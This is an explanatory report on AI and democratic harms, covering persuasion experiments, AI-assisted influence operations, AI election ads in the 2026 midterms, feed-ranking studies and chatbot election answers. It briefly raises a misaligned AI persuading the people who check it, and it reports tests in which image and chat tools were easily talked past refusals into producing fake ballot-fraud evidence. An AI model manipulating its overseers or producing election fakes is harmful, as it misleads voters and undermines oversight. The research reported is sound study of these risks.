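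Participants were poor at spotting false claims. They were about as likely to feel that a partner had lied or made things up when many of the partner's claims were wrong as when few were. This matters for machine takeover as well as for elections because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a misaligned AI might try to persuade the people whose job is to check it. But auditors know that they are dealing with an AI and have reason to be suspicious, so they may be harder to persuade than someone paid to chat about government policy.

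The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers recontacted the participants. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was too small to detect. The AI's lead was only 1.5 pp. A single conversation, even with a very good persuader, seems to have little effect after several months. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

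### Newer models, and a dispute about facts

Chatbots can also be compared with the ads that campaigns already use. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that chatbots running on two of Anthropic's Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the chatbots were more persuasive than ads. The share of people who wanted illegal immigrants to be eligible for in-state college tuition was 20.3 percentage points higher than in the control group after a chat, and 13.5 points higher after a 30- to 60-second ad.

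The chatbots were also more persuasive than the ad on the minimum wage (13.6 pp versus 5.9 pp), but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault had replaced the ad with a blank page. The researchers instead estimated the ad's effect by adjusting a figure from their earlier experiment.

In a second experiment, in November 2025, they compared four companies' models, again by the share of people who changed their position on a policy:

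| Model | Company | Average effect | With instructions to use facts | With a plain instruction to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 18.7 pp | 20.3 pp | 17.4 pp |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 15.6 pp | 11.0 pp | 20.4 pp |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 14.7 pp | 13.6 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 11.8 pp | 13.7 pp | 10.4 pp |

These averages have wide margins of error because the effects varied a lot between issues and between the two sides of each issue. The models still ranked in much the same order throughout, with Claude usually first and Grok usually last.

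The last two columns fit poorly with the theory that AI persuades by supplying facts. The instruction that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments nearly halved GPT-5's effect when Chen, Kalla and Le used it. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable relation to how much people's views changed, whereas suggesting an action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, had a strong one. Those ratings can't establish causes, because a chatbot may suggest a petition only once the person has started to agree.

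It is hard to say who is right. The *Levers* experiments covered hundreds of issues, while Chen, Kalla and Le covered only two but used newer models. The experiment that slowed the AI down doesn't settle the question, because shorter messages contain less of everything, not only fewer facts. Supplying facts probably works well for many models and topics, but it doesn't work well for all of them.

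### From opinions to votes and petitions

People often hold opinions about policy loosely, and they may be more attached to a candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*) therefore ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

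*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the typical shift was a couple of points, "not a huge effect". AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) mentions shifts of 10 points or more among voters who started on the opposite side, but that figure also covers the other countries and the *Levers* experiments.

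Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The figures below compare people who talked to an AI supporting the candidate with people who talked to one supporting the opponent.

| Election | Candidate | Increase in people intending to vote for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 pp |
| | Trump | 2.2 pp |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 pp |
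| | Poilievre | 9.8 pp |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 pp |
| | Nawrocki | 6.3 pp |

Both groups heard from a persuasive AI, so these numbers are larger than what one side could gain by talking to voters who would otherwise hear nothing. For example, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by only 2.1 percentage points during pro-Harris conversations. Nobody observed how participants voted. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not recur in real politics. People who don't expect persuasion may be less guarded, but they may also pay less attention, so the effects could be larger or smaller.

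In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) observed behaviour by having AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform. To count as a signatory, a participant had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 percentage points in the second. Together the experiments collected 17,950 responses.

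They found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy, which let the AI mix all the others, raised it by 23.7 points.

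Hackenburg and colleagues compared so few versions that they could have missed a moderate correlation, but they also found a plausible reason for the mismatch. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who did. Parties need both to win over opponents and to get sympathisers to act, so an experiment that measures only opinions will miss some of what AI could do for a campaign. However, signing a petition takes a minute and voting can take much longer, so the petition results may not apply to voting.

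The comparison with expert humans included a donation test, in which AI and professional canvassers each asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on what participants gave from a new bonus about four and a half months later.

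### Reaching voters, and what a vote costs

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part. A campaign has to find voters and get them to start talking, and many people don't want to discuss immigration policy with a chatbot. The 2025 framework by Chen and colleagues separates receiving a message from accepting it and estimates the cost of each.

Researchers tried recruiting people to talk to a chatbot with ads on Meta's platforms. When they offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 of them (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If one message counts as a conversation, each conversation cost $2.64 with the payment and $3.68 without it. On Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money, a conversation cost $2.39, but Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users.

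In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chat raised support for the immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. If one conversation in twenty produces a lasting supporter, persuading one voter costs as much as twenty conversations, or between $48 and $74. They estimate that conventional video ads cost $100 per persuaded voter.

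That comparison depends heavily on Chen and colleagues' assumptions that chatbots would be as effective outside the laboratory as inside it, but that ads would keep only 1% of their laboratory effect. The 1% was the lowest figure that any of 12 experts gave them, and the median was 14%. With the median, the same formula puts the cost of ads at about $7 per persuaded voter, far below the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and their main conclusion doesn't depend on the price. They think chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat than existing methods because it was hard to get large numbers of people to talk to them. Their 2026 results show a more persuasive chatbot, but not that people are more willing to talk to one.

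A hypothetical campaign shows how much this matters. The numbers are invented, though the first percentage is close to the response to the Meta ad and the second to the American election experiment:

Votes gained = voters targeted × share who converse × share of those who change their vote

1,000,000 × 1% × 3% = 300 votes

Three hundred votes would decide very few elections, although the margin between the two candidates would shift by 600 if all of them came from the main opponent. If only a third of the effect lasted until polling day, the campaign would gain 100 votes. At the Meta prices, 10,000 conversations would cost about $26,000 to $37,000, or roughly $90 to $120 for each of the 300 votes. The campaign could double its gain to 600 votes by making the chatbot twice as persuasive. It may be easier to get the same increase by raising the share of people who converse from 1% to 2%.

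The share could be much higher if nobody had to recruit the voters. Many people already ask chatbots about politics, and whoever controls a popular chatbot could change what it tells them. If 20% of the million discussed the election with it, the same 3% would mean 6,000 votes. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that malicious actors might take over AI systems that people rely on for political information. But their experiments, like the others, tested only chatbots that researchers had set up and paid people to use.

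## What have AI-assisted influence operations and election ads achieved so far?

Outside the laboratory, people running influence operations have to find their own audience. AI has made their articles, images and fake profiles much cheaper to produce, but it has helped them less in finding people to see them. Election campaigns can pay for an audience, and in 2026 American campaigns spent heavily on showing ads made partly with AI. There is still no good evidence that either use of AI has changed an election result.

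### How an influence operation works

Suppose a government wants people abroad to turn against a military alliance. Its contractors invent *personas*, such as a freelance journalist with a photograph and a plausible biography, and write *content* for them to publish. They need a website, a newspaper or social media accounts that real people follow for *distribution*. Other fake accounts then provide *amplification* by liking and repeating the material so that it looks popular. Finally, the contractors see what attracted attention and make *adjustments*.

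Producing election disinformation used to take a lot of people. Around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 doing it, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025). At its height, the operation published almost 1,000 pieces a week. It reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, though researchers still debate how it affected them.

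Williams and colleagues tested whether AI could write material for influence operations. They gave 13 language models 2,200 requests for fake news articles, social media accounts, posts and replies, including false information about when and where to vote in Britain. Most of the models broadly complied, and the few that refused also turned down harmless requests about elections. In experiments with 2,340 people, participants recognised text from almost all the models released since 2022 as AI-written less than half the time, which is no better than guessing. The newest of these models dates from April 2024. Current models can presumably write at least as well, although companies may have changed which requests their models refuse.

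Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator quoted by Michigan Public (2024), said that AI helps operators produce more material and translate it better, but does not solve their main problem, distribution. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* also argues that generative AI makes misinformation in general cheaper to create but not to distribute.

### AI swarms

In 2026 an article in *Science* warned about "AI swarms", large groups of AI-run personas that coordinate with little human direction. Older bots often posted identical text, which made them easy to detect. In a swarm, one persona might complain about the local hospital, a second might pose as a nurse and confirm the story, and the rest might copy whichever wording got the most replies. Residents would think their neighbours agreed with each other. Williams and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, in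 which people start to believe a claim because it seems popular, so a swarm might not need especially persuasive arguments.

*Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* (Murero, 2026) reviews the research on influence operations and separates what AI can do, what operators have done with it, and how this has affected society. The evidence is strongest for the first and weakest for the last. Researchers have shown that AI agents can coordinate tasks with limited human involvement, but there is little evidence that operators use them extensively, and claims of fully autonomous campaigns remain "largely prospective". The table roughly summarizes the evidence, based on Murero's review and on cases that OpenAI has disclosed.

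| Stage | Documented uses of AI | Still mostly a prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Inventing journalists and their biographies | Personas that build relationships for months without human help |
| Content | Writing and translating articles and comments, editing images | Little, since AI can already do most of this |
| Distribution | Writing pitches to editors, and code to automate logins | An AI system that builds its own real audience |
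| Amplification | Writing comments that seem to come from the public | Large groups of accounts that coordinate themselves |
| Adjustment | Rewriting articles to suit a publication, drafting internal reports | Constant testing and revision with nobody supervising |

Murero cautions that limited evidence of effects does not mean there are none, because operations are covert and the technology is new. That is fair, but it gives no reason to assume the effects are large. Murero also thinks the remaining uncertainty is less about whether the risks exist than about their scale and persistence, both of which we need to know to compare them with machine takeover.

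### How far real operations have reached

Researchers often use the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, to rate how far an operation's material has spread. OpenAI rated one operation 1 because it stayed on one platform and attracted little or no engagement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, an operation at level 3 appears on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching authentic audiences. The scale does not measure how many people changed their minds.

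On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had shut down two operations with higher ratings. The first, which it rated 4, came from Iran. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operators, posing as seven invented Western journalists, had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets since July 2025. They used ChatGPT to revise articles, fit them to each publication's rules and write emails to editors. They also used it to generate social media comments, but *ChatGPT, folosit într-o campanie de propagandă iraniană* (Moise, 2026) reports that these seem to have attracted little engagement. The operation reached people mainly because editors accepted its articles.

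One of the outlets, Middle East Monitor, has nearly two million Facebook followers, but nobody has published how many of them read the articles, which the outlet later took down. VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* attributes the work to agents of the Iranian regime. But according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*, OpenAI could not establish who was behind it and thought it looked like the work of a firm for hire.

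The second operation came from Russia, and OpenAI gave it a 5, the highest rating it has given any operation it has disrupted. It ran a supposed think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for a Russian group. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the operation had in one case fed public tensions between Ukraine and Poland. The employees wrote most of the think tank's original content themselves, and the operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports. The operation with the greatest reach therefore depended heavily on human writers. This suggests that a convincing organisation with real staff helps an influence operation more than a large supply of text does, although one case can't show that people are better at this than AI.

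An influence operation's output can make it look more successful than it was. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes the security firm Alethea's findings about Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian state-backed operation. In early October 2026, it targeted the American, Israeli and upcoming French elections at once, using more than 50 fake accounts, over 150,000 posts on X and more than 1,000 bots to boost them. These numbers measure effort, and a bot that shares a post adds nothing to its human audience. The analysis firm Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts that were active on X before the midterms and found that they got most of their attention from within their own circles.

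Engagement figures can be just as misleading. In one earlier case, OpenAI found that an operation had written many of the comments on its own posts. In another, OpenAI (2025) gave an operation a rating of 3, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. Other researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional.

Some successful operations may also have gone undetected. OpenAI can investigate only people who use its products, and a careful operator can use an open model instead. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to what the most competent operators can do.

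### The predictions about 2024

Before the 2024 US election, more than half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on it. Foreign operators used AI that year. Iranian accounts, for example, generated articles for five websites and comments for more than a dozen fake personas on X, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024). But Time (2024) concluded a week before the vote that fears of AI derailing the election appeared overblown.

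Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reach the same conclusion about elections around the world. They argue that traditional sources of influence mattered much more than AI-generated content in 2024, and that people's income, culture and personal circumstances also shape their votes more. This fits earlier research on persuasion. According to GovTech, people who receive new information usually change their beliefs only a little and rarely change their behaviour, and most forms of political persuasion have very small effects at best.

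Simon and Altay also think the focus on AI distracts from bigger threats to democracy, such as stopping people from voting and attacking the integrity of elections. Critics of talk about machine takeover also call it a distraction, but Simon and Altay are making that complaint about one of the near-term harms those critics often mention.

### The ads of the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a tougher test of Simon and Altay's argument, because by then American campaigns were using AI openly and on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of ads that AI had generated or altered. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gives the first count, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the September count. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms*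 (2026) and CNA report the later totals.

| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share | Ads that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% of spending | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 88% of spending | 27% |
| Last weekend before the vote | Close to 300 | Over $187 million | Over 90% of spending | A minority |

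For the whole 2024 cycle, the project had identified less than $50,000 spent promoting AI-generated ads. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) describes the change since then as an increase of more than 3,000 times, but better detection probably explains part of it. The researchers found AI ads by reading news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for suspicious images. They called this "a new line of analysis" in May 2026, so they may have looked much less closely in 2024. Journalists were also more interested in such ads by 2026, which gave the researchers more reports to follow.

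Even within 2026, some of the growth may come from the project's coders finding ads that had already aired, since they had only just started work in May. But 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered since the beginning of April, and better detection is unlikely to explain a rise from thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions. Campaigns almost certainly did use far more AI, though the exact ratio means very little.

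The $187 million is the estimated cost of showing every ad in which the researchers found some AI, even a few seconds of generated stock footage, and not what campaigns paid for AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) puts spending on ads in US Senate races at $267 million for Republicans and $196 million for Democrats in the two weeks from 28 September to 11 October. Known AI ads were a small part of all political advertising that year, though the researchers are sure they missed some.

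Republicans accounted for only about 58% of the Senate spending in those two weeks, so their larger budgets can't explain why they sponsored so many of these ads. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, thinks the reason is that Republicans view AI more favourably, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026). Campaigns of any party have a financial reason to use AI. An ad maker told the New York Times that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

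Many of the ads attacked opponents with invented scenes. In Michigan, one showed Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign released a video showing Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon.

### Did the ads change any votes?

El-Sayed and Talarico both won, in what American media called a "blue tsunami" for the Democrats. In New York, the Republican Bruce Blakeman lost the race for governor after showing an AI-generated Kathy Hochul, the Democratic incumbent, promoting a "political delusion pill". KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* bases the conclusion in its title only on the opinions of strategists and a few voters. A Democratic strategist thought many of the ads were too absurd to work. One voter remembered thinking "this is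 so clearly fake", but could not recall any details.

A defeat doesn't show that the ads had no effect. A candidate who used AI ads and lost by 46% to 54% might have got 45% without them, in which case they helped, or 47%, in which case they put voters off. Paxton's victory in the Republican primary doesn't show that AI ads work either, even though an ad supporting him had shown a fake version of his rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman.

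Measuring the effect would take a control group, which a campaign could create by choosing at random where to show an ad. Neither CNA nor KPBS reports such a comparison from the midterms. The election results make it implausible that AI ads are so powerful that whoever spends most on them wins. But they can't rule out an effect of a point or two, which could decide a close race even though it would be invisible in a landslide.

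The ads could also have effects that don't show up in vote shares. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) mentions a study by New York University's Center for Technology Policy, which suggests that the ads are probably better at mobilising supporters or raising money than at changing anyone's choice of candidate. This fits the petition experiments, where the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the best at getting people to act. Ridout worries that viewers may recognise an ad as fake and still absorb its false claim. He also expects candidates to spend more of their time answering fabrications.

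### What safeguards would catch

US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters in 2026, but that the efforts appeared minimal overall. There was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered the count. This is reassuring, but the government had fewer people looking. It scaled back its election-protection teams in 2025 and has closed the Foreign Malign Influence Center, an intelligence office that dealt with such operations. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had also weakened before the vote. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some operations may come to light only much later.

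Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up their own election units after the government's cuts, although Meta and other social media companies had also shrunk their safety teams in recent years. A company that investigates misuse of its own product has better records than any outsider, but it also decides what to publish.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The researchers first presented six chatbots with false claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud. All six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some small factual errors.

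Chatbots argue well against conspiracy theories, but every image, audio and video tool the researchers tested produced convincing fake evidence for them, such as a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box or an official-looking memo about millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether these fakes were authentic, most got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves.

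Some refusals were easy to get around. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, but Google's Gemini put them back when the researchers asked. By October, Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's chatbot produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and answered such requests with cartoons. Companies can evidently fix these problems, but they can also undo the fixes between tests. The tests show only what the tools can produce, since nobody used the Brennan Center's fakes to deceive voters.

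### Trust, and real evidence that people call fake

Some researchers think election results are the wrong place to look for harm. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't show. Fakes also let people dismiss real evidence as invented. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim from the 2024 campaign that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own pictures.

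Dishonest politicians can dismiss real recordings as AI fakes, an advantage researchers call the *liar's dividend*. A politician recorded taking a bribe can say that AI made the recording, and some voters will believe this because they know that AI could have. The excuse only requires people to know that deepfakes exist, so public warnings about AI may add to the problem.

This is a serious reply to Simon and Altay, because their argument is mainly about who wins elections. But so far the reply rests more on a plausible mechanism and some striking cases than on a measured decline in trust. In a University of California San Diego survey, about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 58% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. People can worry about deepfakes without losing trust in courts, newspapers or election officials. Trust in institutions can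 also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as corruption or a bad economy.

Researchers could test this better by following the same people for several years and checking whether trust falls faster among those who see more fakes. They would need to know what each person had seen online, and social media companies hold most of those records.

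## How do ranking systems, chatbots and automated decisions shape public life?

Social media companies record what people see and click, partly to train their ranking systems. Unlike an influence operation, which has to find an audience, these systems already have one, and they affect what people see even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Much the same is true of a chatbot when someone asks it about a candidate. Software that decides who gets a benefit can leave a family unable to pay the rent, even if it never changes anyone's opinion.

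### How a feed puts posts in order

X, formerly Twitter, opens on a feed called For You. According to X's description of the code, the software first collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a search of everyone else's posts. A model then predicts how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results to score the post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

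Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that X published its working ranking weights on 13 August 2026, and that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to go through the code, reports about sixty predictions for each post. A few thousand candidate posts go in, and 35 reach the user.

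Suppose either of two posts could appear at the top of someone's feed. One is a photo of a new playground, and the other is an accusation that a rival party hates the country. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, are the ones JOPR found in the August code.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
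|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground photo | 20% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Accusation | 4% | 4% | 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 | 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 |

With X's weights, the accusation comes first. If an engineer cuts the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, the photo comes first instead, even if the engineer has no view about playgrounds or politics.

Some weights are negative. The weight for reporting a post is −234, so if the model predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user would report the accusation, the accusation's score would fall by 0.234, to just below zero. JOPR explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The software also adjusts the score after adding it up. For example, it multiplies the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75.

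Published code doesn't fully reveal a feed's effects. Arvind Narayanan made this point about an earlier release in *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). The software then multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but that didn't necessarily multiply their audience by the same amount. What people see affects what they click, which affects later predictions, so only an experiment could reveal the change in reach. Companies also change their weights often. The 2026 release was much larger, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X still withheld the systems that use its chatbot, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

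### Experiments that changed people's feeds

For three months around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. The experiment included more than 20,000 people on each platform. Participants spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or their hostility towards the opposing party (*affective polarisation*). Researchers also found no effect on polarisation in related experiments that hid reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources. Meta had taken emergency measures against unreliable news during part of this period, so the algorithmic feed may have contained less of it than normal.

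*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment conducted without a platform's help. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model scored political posts from 0 to 8 by how many kinds of hostility to opponents or to democracy they expressed, such as support for partisan violence. Posts that scored at least 4 counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the posts in an ordinary feed.

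For some participants, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team removed no posts because they were wary of censorship. For others, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds. Both changes lasted a week. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that, compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder.

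Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years' change in American partisan hostility, which has grown by less than a point a year. The confidence interval for the warmer group ran from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be tiny. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the change lasted. The results also complicate the idea that ranking by engagement favours hostility. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Other studies have found that toxic posts get more engagement.

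A longer experiment found a similarly small effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. One ranking moved up posts that expressed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from 95 credible sources. On average across the five rankings, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

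With the new rankings, participants spent about 19 seconds more per day on X, but 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit. They also reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform could achieve more by changing the feed for everyone, partly because people who write posts would adapt to it.

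### Switching X's algorithm on and off

These browser experiments tested rankings designed by researchers. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the one X actually used. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one and paid them to use it for seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm.

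| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 pp | +0.9 pp |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 pp | +0.2 pp |

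All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% in the chronological feed to 17.1%, while the share of liberal posts barely differed. It cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3% and raised the share from political activists. People who switched the algorithm on also began following more conservative activists.

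### Why the experiments disagree

The Meta experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on X either. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced them to. At the end of the study, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. Because turning the algorithm off doesn't restore the feed someone would have had without it, the Meta result is only weak evidence that Facebook's algorithm had never affected anyone's politics.

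Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed are easier to influence with an algorithm than people who had kept the default. They were somewhat older and better educated, for instance. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. An experiment that randomly assigned feeds to new users would avoid this problem.

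The experiments also measured different things. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than party identity, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change. This could explain why X's algorithm changed views about Ukraine but not partisanship. Hostility did fall when Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, perhaps because those posts were the part of the feed most likely to cause it. A chronological feed changes many parts of the feed at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

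Finally, X users talk more about politics than Facebook users do, and in 2023 X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to supporters of both parties. It seems to have shifted opinions mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might push people in opposite directions and leave the average opinion unchanged.

### Asking a chatbot about an election

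In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says that roughly half of Americans now use AI chatbots and one in four uses them daily. Those figures cover all uses, not just politics. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that about 13% of eligible voters there had used chatbots for information relevant to the 2024 general election. AI summaries in search results also reach people who never chose to ask a chatbot, and many of them read no further. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't.

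Chatbots' answers about news and elections often contain mistakes. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers to questions about the news for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources, and major accuracy problems in 20%. The chatbots that the Brennan Center tested in 2026 rejected every conspiracy theory about elections in the tests but got many details wrong. Half of their responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. Some citations had broken links, many of them to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

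How much an error matters depends on the question. A chatbot that correctly explains that nobody rigged the voting machines still leaves the user better informed if it gets a date wrong, but a user who is told the wrong election date may not vote. Norden is worried about practical questions like the election date, which the Brennan Center did not test. He is less worried about conspiracy theories, because new ones tend to repeat old themes that chatbots can already rebut. A new rumour about a little-known candidate is harder to rebut, since there may be nothing reliable for the chatbot to find.

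A chatbot that makes many errors can still inform people as well as the sources they would otherwise use. In experiments by the AI Security Institute, people researched political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search, and both groups' knowledge improved by about the same amount. Critics often compare chatbots with a perfect source rather than with the imperfect ones most voters used before.

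Chatbots can also be slanted without stating anything false. In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to political questions, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived most of the models as leaning left. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. The study did not measure whether reading the answers changes anyone's politics.

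The same result shows how easily a company can alter what its chatbot says. Developers give a chatbot standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, which users normally don't see. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users noticed because the replies were odd, but they would probably miss a subtler change, such as a chatbot becoming slightly less favourable towards one candidate.

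System prompts may also affect what a chatbot agrees to do. When the Brennan Center asked chatbots for 100 prompts that could generate fake evidence of election fraud, most refused, but Grok wrote them. Norden guesses that Grok complied because xAI's published instructions did not list election disinformation as a forbidden activity. In a later test, Grok no longer mentioned that election disinformation was allowed, but it still wrote the prompts.

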